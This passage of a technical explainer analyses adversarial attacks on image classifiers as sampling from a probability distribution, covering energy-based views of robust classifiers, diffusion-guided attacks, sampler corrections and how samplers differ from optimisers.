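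Their method adds no noise after the random start, so it is an optimiser. The clear digits in Zhang and Wischik's experiment are therefore evidence about robust classifiers more than about sampling. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) similarly reports that diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in stages, produced better images when steered with gradients from a robust classifier than with gradients from an ordinary one.

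### A classifier as an energy-based model

Ordinary training teaches a classifier which label goes with an image, but not how likely the image itself is. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, show that the logits can define both. They set the energy of an image together with a label to minus the label's logit:

E(x, y) = −logit_y(x).

The energy of the image alone is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits:

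E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(logit_y(x)).

In the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the energy of the image with the label "dog" is −1 and the energy of the image alone is −2.41. The difference, 1.41, is exactly the cross-entropy for "dog". Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, use this identity to analyse adversarial training:

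cross-entropy = E(x, y) − E(x).

Adding 5 to all three logits lowers both energies by 5 and leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. The energy-based model now makes this image 148 times as likely as before, relative to other images. Ordinary training uses only the cross-entropy, so it doesn't control this relative likelihood.

The victim distribution has the same gap. With cross-entropy as the attack loss, it becomes

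p_vic(x') ∝ exp(−c2·[E(x', t) − E(x')]) = p(t | x')^c2,

which is the classifier's probability for the target label, raised to the power c2. Suppose one image has logits of −3, 1 and −3, and another has 2, 5.4 and 0. The classifier gives both a probability of 96% for "dog", so they are equally likely under the victim distribution. But their exponentials sum to 2.8 and 230, so the energy-based model makes the second image about 80 times as likely as the first. An attack that lowers cross-entropy can therefore succeed by weakening the evidence for every other class, without adding anything that looks like a dog.

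Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-Based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training*, split the gradient of a targeted attack into two parts. One raises the target class's logit. The other lowers the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits, which makes the image less likely under the model. Dropping the second part gives a sampler for images of the target class, and reversing its sign, so that each step also makes the image more likely, improved the images in their experiments. Zhu and colleagues also got better pictures of ships from a robust classifier when they followed the gradient of E(x, y) alone.

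The missing factor isn't necessarily a problem for an attacker, because the distance distribution is supposed to keep the image realistic and the victim distribution only has to ensure that the image gets the intended label.

### How adversarial training shapes the energy

Researchers usually train an energy-based model by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of samples drawn from the model. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way while also minimising the usual cross-entropy loss, and drew the samples with Langevin steps. The classifier reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard network, and could also generate images, with an FID of 38.4. They noted that adversarial training is similar because it also alternates between changing inputs by gradient steps and correcting the network's response to them.

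Wang and colleagues derived the similarity by splitting the gradient for energy-based training into two parts. One part is the gradient of adversarial training, if adversarial examples replace samples from the model. They call the result biased because PGD starts from real images and stays close to them, whereas a proper sampler would explore the whole distribution. Ordinary training corresponds to a cruder substitution, where the real images themselves replace the samples. The network then gets no correction on any other input, which would explain why sampling from it gives poor images.

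Zhu and colleagues tracked the energies over 50 rounds of adversarial training. The attacks raised E(x, y) for the correct label and the weight updates lowered it again, which should leave a low, flat region around real images. They also plotted the energy around one CIFAR-10 photograph. In the ordinary classifier, the photograph had a high energy and the low-energy region was elsewhere, so a chain moving towards lower energy would move away from realistic images. In the robust classifier, the energy surface around the photograph was lower and smoother.

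A plot of one photograph along two random directions is weak evidence, but another experiment supports the explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained three classifiers without attacks, on images with different amounts of random noise. All three had nearly the same accuracy on clean images. The one trained with the least noise generated shapes that were hard to recognise, the middle one generated the outline of a ship, and the one trained with the most noise generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. Random noise also raises the energy, but it must be stronger than an attack to have the same effect.

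Replacing the sampler with an optimiser seems to help when training these combined models. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) describes a method by Yin and colleagues that uses PGD instead of Langevin sampling and reaches an FID of about 9 on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues also split training into two stages, so PGD may not explain all of the improvement over Grathwohl and colleagues' FID of 38.4.

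### Why samples drift towards the target class

If the victim distribution of a robust classifier consists of clear 9s and the distance distribution is concentrated around one handwritten 7, few images are likely under both, and the normalised product doesn't show how few.

Suppose that along one direction in image space, both distributions are Gaussians with standard deviation 1, one centred at 0 and the other at 10. Their product is a Gaussian centred at 5, so 5 is its most likely point, even though each original distribution's density there is only about four millionths of its peak.

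The compromise is visible in images. When Zhang and Wischik sampled with L2 distance and cross-entropy against a robust MNIST classifier, the altered digits showed a "shadow" of the target digit. With the margin loss, the digits turned grey instead. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor samples to the small overlap between the two distributions, since realistic images seldom come from regions where either density is low.

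The drift also affects optimisers. Zhang and Wischik ran targeted PGD against the same kind of classifier and had to allow changes of up to 5 in L2 distance before most attacks succeeded. At that distance, the successful images had usually lost their original meaning. If a 7 has become a 9 and the classifier labels it 9, the classifier is right and the image isn't an adversarial example. This happens more often with a robust classifier, because the most direct way to get the target label is to turn the image into a real example of the target class.

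Both papers widen the distance distribution to include other images a person would accept as equivalent to the original. For a digit, these might be rotated or slightly bent copies. More of the distribution then overlaps with the victim distribution.

### Discarding failed draws

A draw from the adversarial distribution doesn't always fool the classifier. In the one-pixel example, the distribution is centred on the boundary at 0.6, so half of the draws fail. Zhang and Wischik discard every draw that the classifier doesn't give the target label. If the original draws were exact, the remaining ones are exact samples from the adversarial distribution restricted to successful images.

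The choice of attack loss affects which images remain. The example's loss, 0.6 − x', keeps falling after the classifier is fooled, as cross-entropy does. A margin loss would stop falling at zero, so f would be 0.6 − x' below the boundary and 0 above it. The next table compares the two losses for the same pixel, whose original value is 0.5.

| Attack loss | c2 | Draws that fool the classifier | Average pixel value among those draws |
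|---|---|---|---|
| None (distance distribution alone) | 0 | 16% | 0.65 |
| Margin | 10 | 34% | 0.65 |
| Margin | 20 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Keeps falling | 10 | 50% | 0.68 |
| Keeps falling | 20 | 84% | 0.73 |

When f is the margin, raising c2 makes success more frequent without moving the successful draws farther from the original, whatever the image size. The margin is zero for every image that gets the target label, so exp(−c2·f) equals 1 for all of them and their relative probabilities depend only on the distance distribution. Cross-entropy still gives more weight to images that the classifier labels more confidently, and with a robust classifier these tend to look more like the target class.

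Zhang and Wischik's results fit this calculation. The margin loss worked better than cross-entropy with both distance terms they tried, and the classifier's probability for the target stayed relatively low. When they sampled from the victim distribution alone, the images made with the margin loss also had the least recognisable content of the four losses they compared.

Discarding failures takes many draws per success when the two distributions barely overlap. In the first row of the table, an attacker needs about six draws for each success, and for a real image, draws from the distance distribution alone might almost never succeed. The classifier term is there to make successful draws common enough to collect.

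### Ranking the rest

Some draws that fool the victim are still poor images, so Zhang and Wischik rank the successful draws. They sort them by the probability that a second classifier, trained on ordinary images and altered copies, gives to the original label. They keep a fixed top percentage, then choose the images with the lowest energy under the model that supplies the distance distribution. In their 2023 experiments, they started with 2,000 draws for each original and target and ended with 100 images. If 1,200 of the 2,000 draws fooled the victim and the cut-off were 10%, 120 would reach the final ranking.

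Energy alone was not a reliable guide to quality. For a handwritten 0 with 1 as the target, Zhang and Wischik collected 4,641 successful draws and sorted them by energy. Some of the top-ranked images looked bad, and such images often got a low probability for the original label. Zhang and Wischik addressed this by keeping only the 10% that the second classifier rated most probable as a 0, then sorting those by energy. Likelihood can be misleading in other generative models too. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that an input with a high density can be nearly impossible to draw if the density around it is very low.

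Discarding failures leaves samples from a distribution that the attacker can write down. Ranking the samples and keeping the best 100 of 2,000 turns the procedure into a search, with the sampler supplying the candidates. The distribution of the kept images then also depends on the number of draws, the cut-off and the second classifier, none of which appears in p_adv.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues use a simpler rule. They take ten draws and keep the one where the victim ranks the target class highest. If several tie, a conservative version picks the one with the lowest target probability, to stay close to the original subject, while an aggressive version picks the one with the highest, to make the attack stronger.

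### What sampling offers an attacker

Theorem 1 supports the claim that the sampling approach extends the older optimisation approach, since the sampler uses the same distance term, attack loss and weights as the optimiser. But the theorem applies to Langevin sampling and doesn't imply that an ordinary optimiser's output is a draw from p_adv.

The probabilistic form also lets an attacker change the definition of similarity. Any density centred on the original can serve as the distance distribution, and its negative logarithm then replaces c1·D. For instance, an attacker could train a diffusion model on altered copies of the original, choosing the copies to define which changes preserve the meaning. The original image is optional. In 2018, Song and colleagues generated adversarial images starting from a class instead of a particular picture. Zhang and Wischik include this case by replacing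 the density around one image with a density for the whole class.

Optimisers can also use a learned density, as Uesato and colleagues did against the PixelCNN detector. The advantage of sampling is that generative models are designed for it, so the attacker can reuse the models' sampling procedures with an extra term for the classifier.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues say a key advantage of sampling is that users can draw many examples and choose among them. They acknowledge that deterministic attacks may also give different results on repeated runs, but say this variation isn't by design. That is less true of PGD with random restarts, which deliberately varies its starting points. Santurkar and colleagues obtained diverse images in the same way. But restarts lack a stated density that sets how often each result appears. If one group of successful images has twice the probability of another,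 an exact sampler returns it twice as often.

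## Replacing geometric distance with a generative model

Geometric distances are a poor basis for distance distributions. If a handwritten 1 with a stroke 20 pixels tall, white on black, is moved one pixel to the right, nobody would read it differently. But 20 pixels turn white and 20 turn black, so the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, which is more than the limit of 5 at which PGD had usually destroyed a digit's meaning. With the squared distance and c1 = 50, the shifted digit's density is e^−2000 times the original's. Zhang and Wischik therefore replace the Gaussian with a generative model, which learns from examples which images count as similar.

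### Learning what counts as the same image

For MNIST, they train a separate energy-based model for each original digit, using copies of that digit that they have shifted, rotated, scaled or warped. To warp a digit, they lay a grid of 5 × 5 control points over it, move each point by a small Gaussian amount, and bend the image smoothly to follow the points. The copies need enough variety to keep the model from overfitting, but not so much that their meaning changes, as when a 6 rotated by half a turn becomes a 9.

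The trained energy E takes the place of c1·D in the Langevin update, which leaves one weight, c, on the attack loss.

Photographs are harder to vary by rule. For ImageNet, Zhang and Wischik take a diffusion model already trained on many photographs and fine-tune it (train it further) on the one original. The attacker doesn't have to list transformations, because the variations come from what the model learned earlier about how such scenes can differ.

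The amount of fine-tuning now controls the width of the distribution, as c1 did for the Gaussian. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on a single image collapses if training goes on too long. No formula converts the number of training steps into a width, so two attackers who use the same original and the same c may sample from quite different distributions. The method is also slow because fine-tuning takes about 20 minutes per original on an Nvidia H100 processor.

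### How a diffusion model generates an image

A diffusion model learns to undo a process that gradually buries an image in noise. Each of T steps shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise z:

x_t = √(1 − β_t)·x_(t−1) + √β_t·z.

The small number β_t sets the amount of noise. Many Gaussian steps combine into one, so we can also jump from the clean image x_0 straight to step t:

x_t = √a_t·x_0 + √(1 − a_t)·z,

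where a_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, which makes x_T almost pure noise.

A neural network learns to predict the noise z from the noisy image x_t. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards, drawing each x_(t−1) from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance Σ come from the network's output. Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − a_t) gives the gradient of the noisy images' log-density.

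At any step, subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the finished image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t)·predicted z) / √a_t.

Tweedie's formula, from statistics, implies that with a perfect network this estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t, weighted by their probability. The average is blurred early in sampling because many images are still possible.

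### Adding the classifier to each step

The adversarial distribution multiplies the diffusion model's density for x_0 by exp(−c·f(x_0)). The difficulty is that x_0 doesn't exist until the last step. Zhang and Wischik's Theorem 2 gets round this in four moves:

1. Split exp(−c·f(x_0)) into T equal factors, exp(−(c/T)·f(x_0)), and assign one to each denoising step.
2. Put the clean estimate x̂_0 in place of x_0.
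3. Treat f as a straight line near the mean μ. If g is minus the gradient of f(x̂_0) there, the logarithm of the factor is a constant plus (c/T)·g·(x_(t−1) − μ).
4. Add the logarithm of the denoising Gaussian, which for one pixel is −(x_(t−1) − μ)²/(2Σ) plus a constant, and complete the square.

The result is another Gaussian with the same variance Σ and the mean

μ + (c/T)·Σ·g.

The attacker runs the ordinary sampler and shifts each mean in the direction that lowers the attack loss. To keep more of the original, the attacker can start from a partly noised copy instead of pure noise. The third move assumes that Σ is small, which is more accurate when T is large.

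The printed theorem computes the clean estimate from x_t but differentiates it with respect to x_(t−1). This is an error, because x_t is already fixed at that point and the gradient would be zero. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) restates the formula with the estimate computed from x_(t−1), which fixes the error. Zhang and Wischik's pseudocode takes the gradient at x_t, on the assumption that the gradient hardly changes in one step.

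For a step in numbers, take a single pixel, rescaled so that the distance distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Let f = −x_0, c = 2 and T = 100. Suppose the sampler has reached x_t = 1, where a_t = 0.64 and β_t = 0.02. A perfect network predicts noise of 0.6, so the clean estimate is (1 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.8. The unguided step has mean 0.990 and variance 0.02. The clean estimate rises by 0.8 for each unit that the noisy pixel rises, so g = 0.8, and the shift is

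(2/100) × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.00032.

The noise in the same step has a standard deviation of 0.14, more than 400 times as large.

### Why the steps miss the product

In this example, the product of exp(−x²/2) and exp(2x) is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, but the guided steps together move the mean of the finished pixel to only about 0.02. The sampler behaves as if c were divided by T.

The error comes from the first move, splitting the factor. The split is correct for a density over whole paths from noise to image, but the sampler draws one step at a time from a normalised Gaussian, and the normalising constants depend on x_t. Without those constants, early steps do too little to favour noisy images that could later become successful adversarial examples.

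*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact step. It multiplies the denoising Gaussian by the full factor each time. For a noisy image, this factor is the average of exp(−c·f(x_0)) over the clean images it could become. This doesn't count the classifier T times, because each step's normalising constant cancels the factor from the step before. In the one-pixel example, the shift becomes 0.032 and the final mean is correctly 2.

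An attacker can compensate for weak guidance by raising c, and Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues use a large value, c = 30 with 250 steps. But c is then a parameter tuned by results and is no longer the weight in the stated product.

Using the full factor isn't enough either, because the average over possible clean images is intractable for a real classifier. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two clean images, and the classifier gives the target a probability of 90% for one and 10% for the other. With cross-entropy and c = 10, the correct factor is the average of 0.9^10 and 0.1^10, which is 0.174. Averaging the probabilities first and then raising the result to the tenth power gives 0.001. The guided step is an even cruder approximation, because it averages the two images and runs the classifier on the result.

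Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, describe the same problem for products of diffusion models in general. Adding two models' log-density gradients gives the gradient for the product of their densities at the current noise level. The reverse sampler needs the gradient for a different density, the one produced by multiplying the clean distributions and then adding noise. For example, multiplying a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 by one with mean 3 and variance 1/2 gives a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/3. Adding noise of variance 1 to that product gives mean 2 and variance 1.33. Adding the noise to each factor and then multiplying gives mean 1.71 and variance 0.86. The two results agree only when no noise remains, so the sampler takes all its earlier steps towards the wrong distributions.

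Classifier guidance is exact only when c = 1 and the classifier gives correct probabilities for noisy images. By Bayes' rule, the gradients then add up correctly at every noise level. Attackers usually meet neither condition, because the victim classifier was trained on clean images and they want c well above 1.

### Settling at each noise level

Du and colleagues keep the summed gradients and change the sampler. Before each reduction in noise, they run several steps of Langevin or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The latter gives the image a random momentum and simulates its motion. The multiplied densities then serve only as intermediate targets, so they need not match the noised product. The chain settles into each density in turn, and the last one, at zero noise, is the product itself.

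The Langevin version is easy to add to existing code. It repeats the denoising step without lowering the noise level and multiplies the added noise by √2, which gives the variance of 2η that Langevin sampling requires. Diffusion code often clips intermediate images to the allowed pixel range, but this clipping has to be removed because the chains drifted to uniform textures with it.

On ImageNet, Du and colleagues combined an unconditional diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy images. The table gives the share of samples that a classifier assigned to the intended class, along with FID (lower is better).

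| Sampler | Intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guided denoising | 18.6% | 30.5 |
| Langevin steps at each noise level | 65.8% | 30.5 |
| Hamiltonian steps, no accept-or-reject rule | 89.9% | 26.9 |
| Hamiltonian steps with the Metropolis–Hastings rule | 94.6% | 30.5 |

Overweighting the classifier could also raise the first figure, but FID didn't get worse, which counts against that explanation. The experiment is weaker evidence about the order of noising and multiplying. It weighted the two gradients equally, which is exact if both networks are perfect, so the poor result in the first row must come partly from imperfect networks or coarse steps.

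A two-dimensional test, where the true product is known, gives more direct evidence. Ordinary denoising produced samples with an average log-likelihood of −6.5 under the product, and the chains raised this to between 1.8 and 2.7. Ordinary denoising with as many network evaluations as the chains reached only −2.9, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

The Metropolis–Hastings rule compares two densities, but a standard diffusion network supplies only gradients. Du and colleagues therefore train a network that outputs an energy and differentiate it to get the gradients, which doubles the memory and computation. Sampling with chains can also take five times as long as ordinary denoising. The method failed in their tests when the two distributions didn't overlap, which is a worse problem for an attacker facing a robust classifier.

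### Weighting and copying chains

Wu and colleagues leave the guided step as it is and correct for its errors afterwards. They run K chains side by side, which they call particles. Write h for the classifier factor computed from the clean estimate, the quantity that only approximates the correct average. After each guided step, a chain receives the weight

[p(x_(t−1) | x_t) · h(x_(t−1))] / [p_guided(x_(t−1) | x_t) · h(x_t)].

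If h and the guided step were exact, every weight would be 1. Otherwise, a chain gets a high weight if the guided step produces it too rarely. The algorithm then redraws the K chains with probability proportional to their weights. If two chains have weights 3 and 1, each chain in the next round has a 75% chance of being a copy of the first.

As K grows, the weighted chains approach the diffusion model's density multiplied by the classifier factor, even if h is crude at the intermediate steps, provided it is exact at the last one, where the clean image is available. In two-dimensional tests, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/K. Plain guidance is the same algorithm with K = 1, and drawing more independent images from it did not reduce the error. On MNIST, most of the images plain guidance generated for the class 7 didn't look like a 7, while with 64 particles the classifier recognised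 nearly all samples as the intended digit.

Running K weighted chains takes K times the computation of running one. That may matter little here, since Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues already make ten draws for each attack and keep one. Weighting ten chains as they run would take about the same computation and bring the result closer to the adversarial distribution, although ten may be far too few when the overlap is small. Weighting unguided draws by the classifier also converges in principle, but the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the gap between the diffusion model's distribution and the target.

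Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derive weights of this kind for continuous time, where the steps become infinitely small. They write down how the desired density should change as the noise falls, subtract the change that the summed gradients produce, and put the remainder into the weights. For a product of two diffusion models with noisy densities q1 and q2, their rules make the logarithm of a chain's weight grow at the rate

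σ² · (∇log q1 · ∇log q2),

plus a constant that cancels between chains. Here σ sets the amount of noise in the sampler. A chain gains weight where the two gradients point the same way and loses it where they oppose each other. In an attack they will often oppose each other, since one pulls towards the original and the other towards the target label.

Computing these weights takes almost no extra work, because the sampler has already computed both gradients. But the derivation assumes that the gradients are exact and that both factors are diffusion models with the same noising process. A victim classifier is not a diffusion model, so Wu and colleagues' method fits the attack more directly.

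Both attacks described here run the plain guided sampler without any of these corrections, so their images follow a different distribution from the product in the formula, one that depends on c, T and the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues start from the same product but move further from sampling, using deterministic denoising steps to search the images a diffusion model can make. At each step, they query the victim classifier, use its output probabilities to find a small change that helps the attack, and stop querying for that step once it errs.

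### From one image to many images of one object

Corrections can't help an attacker much if hardly any image is likely under both distributions. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues therefore widen the distance distribution to cover a whole object, such as one particular corgi in any pose and against any background. They call this a concept. In the formula, a set of images replaces the single original, and an attack on one image is the special case where the set has one image.

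They used 26 of the 30 pets, toys and household things in DreamBooth, a collection with a handful of photographs of each. The photographs of an object tend to share a background, so the team fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on the object, had the language model GPT-4o write varied prompts, and generated 30 more pictures. They then fine-tuned a second diffusion model on the enlarged set for about eight hours and used it as the distance distribution. What counts as the same object therefore depends partly on the pictures generated by Stable Diffusion XL.

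The argument for widening uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p, q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples x from p. It is zero when the distributions are equal and large when p often produces inputs to which q assigns very low probability. Swapping p and q generally changes its value.

The theorem takes p to be the victim distribution and q a Gibbs distribution around a centre m:

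q(x) = exp(−b·D(x, m)) / Z(b).

A smaller b gives a wider distribution. The part of KL(p, q) that depends on b is b times the average of D under p, plus log Z(b). Differentiating gives

dKL/db = (average D under p) − (average D under q).

Widening q therefore lowers the divergence as long as draws from the victim distribution lie farther from the centre, on average, than draws from q. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues say that this condition always holds in their setting, since otherwise q wouldn't be concentrated around the original. That is a reasonable assumption about q if the distribution is moderately wide, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

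The theorem also covers only changes in b, with D and the centre fixed. Going from one photograph of a corgi to 30 changes the shape of the distribution as well, so the theorem doesn't apply. A smaller divergence also doesn't mean that the images still show the corgi, because a distribution wide enough to include other dogs could be even closer to the victim distribution.

### Measuring the gap in the other direction

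The experiment estimates KL(distance, victim), whereas the theorem concerns KL(victim, distance). The experimental direction is easier to work with because it needs draws only from the two fine-tuned models, and the victim distribution's unknown normalising constant cancels when one divergence is subtracted from the other. But a result in one direction doesn't imply the same result in the other. Let the victim distribution be a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and widen a distance distribution centred at 0:

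| Standard deviation of the distance distribution | KL(victim, distance) | KL(distance, victim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 50.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 97.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 246.5 |

Widening lowers the theorem's divergence until the standard deviation is just above 10, where the condition fails. The experiment's divergence rises throughout.

For each object, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues estimated KL(distance, victim) for the model of the whole object and subtracted the value for a model of one image. They repeated this for 30 target classes. The average difference was negative for all 26 objects, which favours the wider distribution, and ranged from −219 to −12,402. For four objects, the reported spread was larger than the size of the average, as in −326 ± 2,812 and −3,204 ± 4,447, so the data for those four don't establish that the difference is negative for any given target.

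These numbers also depend on a correction. A diffusion model's likelihood, for which only a lower bound is computed in practice, depends on fine texture as well as content. The team therefore subtracted the log-likelihood under a reference model, for which they recommend using the diffusion model before fine-tuning. They justify the correction by assuming that the reference term has the same average for both fine-tuned models, but concede that this may not hold in practice.

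The average of log p_dis − log p_reference over draws from p_dis is the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the reference, which is the general-purpose model that both models started from. The corrected estimate therefore compares how far the two models have moved from that starting point, then adds a term for the classifier. A model narrowed to one photograph has probably moved farther than the other, which by itself would make the difference negative.

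The classifier probably contributes little to the differences. At c = 30, the value used in the attacks, raising the target's probability from one in a million to certainty would change the estimate by only 414, and most of the differences are in the thousands. The differences are good evidence that the object models are broader than the single-image models, but much weaker evidence that the object models are closer to the victim distribution. Attacks using the object models fooled the victim more often, which is better support for widening.

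### A new picture instead of an altered one

The concept-based attack makes a new photograph, with a new pose and setting, that need not be close in pixels to any existing one. An error on such a picture is not evidence about robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, because the picture is outside every set of perturbed images that the test allows.

It may also be an ordinary classification error. Classifiers make mistakes on unusual views and backgrounds without any attacker, so it is useful to compare the attack's success rate with how often images drawn from the distance distribution alone fool the model. This matters most for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success. When the background is free to change, an object of the target class can also appear in the image, such as a coffee mug beside the corgi, which makes "coffee mug" a defensible label.

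Whether the wider attack is a realistic threat depends on who supplies the picture. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues give the example of someone advertising a banned weapon on a second-hand marketplace. The seller needs buyers to recognise the exact model without the platform's filter detecting it. The background is unimportant, so the seller can keep generating new pictures until one works. An attacker who has to keep the viewpoint and background fixed has far fewer pictures to choose from, and the overlap between the two distributions may again be too small.

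## Do an optimiser and a sampler return the same inputs?

The optimiser and the sampler return the same input only in the limit of zero temperature, and only if L has a single lowest point and the optimiser finds it. At any higher temperature, the sampler's draws spread out around that point. This spread adds up over the thousands of dimensions in an image, so a typical draw can be worse than the unaltered image by the attacker's own objective.

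### A linear example

Write d for the change x' − x. Suppose the attack loss is f = −w·d, where w is a fixed direction of length 1, and the classifier errs when w·d exceeds 1. The shortest successful change is then w itself. With squared L2 distance, the combined objective is

L = c1·|d|² − c2·w·d = c1·|d − d*|² − c2²/(4·c1), where d* = c2·w/(2·c1).

An optimiser returns d*. A sampler draws from the Gibbs distribution, which at temperature 1 is a Gaussian centred on d* with variance 1/(2·c1) for each pixel value. The average of many draws therefore approaches d*, although a single draw may be far from it.

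A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If we ignore the limits on those values and set c2 = 3·c1, d* has a length of 1.5 and the squared length of a draw averages 1.5² + 3,072/(2·c1).

| c1 | Noise in each pixel value (standard deviation) | Typical length of the change | Draws that fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 55 | 69% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5.7 | over 99.999% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 1.6 | practically all |

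The optimiser's answer is the same in all three rows. Keeping c1 at 0.5 and lowering the temperature to 0.01 and then 0.0001 would produce the same three distributions.

The density is highest at d*, but very little volume lies near it. In the first row, most draws lie about 55 from d*. Halving that distance multiplies the density by about 10^500 but divides the volume of a thin shell by about 10^924, so the outer shell holds far more of the probability. This effect, called concentration of measure, also makes the lengths nearly constant. In the middle row, they vary by only about 0.07 around 5.7.

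At temperature τ, each pixel value adds τ/2 to the average energy, so draws at temperature 1 average 1,536 above the minimum. The unaltered image is 2.25·c1 above the minimum, which is 1.1 in the first row, 112.5 in the second and 11,250 in the third. A typical draw therefore has a lower L than the unaltered image only in the third row.

Keeping the best of many draws hardly helps. In the middle row, the shortest of 2,000 draws would still have a length of about 5.5. Averaging the 2,000 draws would reduce the length to about 1.505. This works because the distribution has a single central peak. If the adversarial examples formed two separate groups, the average could fall between them and not be adversarial.

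An attacker could instead forbid long changes by making the distance distribution uniform over all changes of length up to 1.5. Nearly all of these changes are almost at right angles to w, so c2 has to be about 2,460 for half of the draws to fool the classifier. An optimiser needs only a positive c2, because it moves as far in the direction of w as the limit allows, however gentle the slope is.

A sampler needs a lower temperature for larger images. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, so the temperature must be 49 times lower to keep the total noise the same length.

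### Random noise and adversarial noise

In the middle row of the table, the noise is 3.7 times as long as d*, but it almost never undoes the attack because its component along w has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Noise in the other 3,071 directions doesn't affect this classifier.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how far an image must move along a random direction, either way, before its label changes. For a linear classifier of images with n pixel values, this distance is about √n times the shortest distance to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest adversarial change. In the example, √n is 55 and the median distance along a random direction is 82, compared with 1 along the best direction.

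An attacker can also search for the best change among combinations of m random directions. This reduces the required length to about √(n/m) times that of the shortest adversarial change, where n is the number of dimensions in the image space. If m is 1% of n, the factor is 10, so an attacker restricted to a small random part of the space can still find fairly small changes.

For nonlinear classifiers, the proof by Fawzi and his co-authors needs a nearly flat decision boundary, with flatness measured by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. With one random direction and 3,072 pixel values, that radius must be at least 15,000 times the image's distance from the boundary. They didn't prove that trained networks satisfy this, but their formula accurately predicted the robustness of several deep networks, which suggests that the boundaries are quite flat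 near ordinary images. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found the same √n scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise when a linear classifier's weights point in a random direction, and also reported accurate predictions for deep networks.

These results explain why a sampler with a Gaussian distance distribution can have a high success rate and still do badly under a limit on L2 distance. Most of the length of the change comes from the noise, and the small part that fools the classifier comes from the gradient of the attack loss.

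### When the sampler picks a different region

With a nonlinear classifier, the two methods may tend to return different groups of adversarial examples. An optimiser that finds the global minimum returns it however narrow the surrounding region is, whereas the chance that a sampler returns an example from a region depends on both the region's depth and its volume.

Suppose a space of 3,072 dimensions has two bowl-shaped regions, A and B. The bottom of A is lower by 1, but A's energy rises 1% faster with squared distance in every direction. This makes A's share of the volume smaller by a factor of 1.01^1,536, or about 4.3 million. At temperature 1, A's extra depth offsets this by a factor of only 2.7, so the sampler returns about 1.6 million draws from B for each one from A. The two regions become equally likely at a temperature of about 0.065, and below that the sampler returns more draws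 from A.

This preference for wide regions could help an attacker. The transfer attacks that average gradients over nearby points do so to find flat regions, whereas a sampler favours them without any extra mechanism.

A learned distance distribution also changes what a typical draw looks like. Under a Gaussian, the most likely image is the original and a typical draw is the original with added grain. A good generative model typically produces a realistic picture, though its most likely image may be an odd one. It therefore makes sense to want the sampler to match the optimiser when the distance is geometric, but with a learned density the attacker may prefer a typical draw to the most likely image.

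### A check on published coefficients

For a published figure of altered MNIST digits, Zhang and Wischik give c1 = 0.001 and c2 = 0.01, with plain L2 distance and cross-entropy. Two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can be at most √784 = 28 apart, so at temperature 1 the distance factor, exp(−c1·D), stays between 0.972 and 1. It favours the original over the most distant possible image by less than 3%.

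The classifier factor is weak too. It equals the target class's probability raised to the power 0.01, so an image that the classifier is certain belongs to the target class is only 15% more likely than one it gives a one-in-a-million chance of belonging. The factor would have a large effect only where the cross-entropy reached the hundreds. Draws from such a flat density should look like static, with each pixel about equally likely to take any value from black to white.

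The published images are recognisable digits with traces of the target class. The chains most likely added much less noise than the formula requires, which amounts to a temperature far below 1. For the distance factor alone to keep typical draws within an L2 distance of 5, the temperature would have to be about 0.000006 and each noise step about 400 times smaller. Sampling at that temperature would be equivalent to sampling at temperature 1 with weights of about 160 and 1,600.

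This is an inference from the coefficients. Zhang and Wischik don't give the step size or the amount of noise for these chains, and the instructions published with their code cover only the ImageNet experiments. Chains that stopped early, or code that scales the loss differently from the formula, could also have contributed.

The experiments with a learned distance distribution raise a similar doubt, because their listed value of c2 is also 0.01. With that value and the margin loss, an image that fools the classifier is only about 10% more likely than an equally realistic one with a margin of 10. At temperature 1, the classifier would hardly influence which images appear. The images may still be effective attacks, but they are weak evidence about what the stated distribution contains.

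### Which task is harder?

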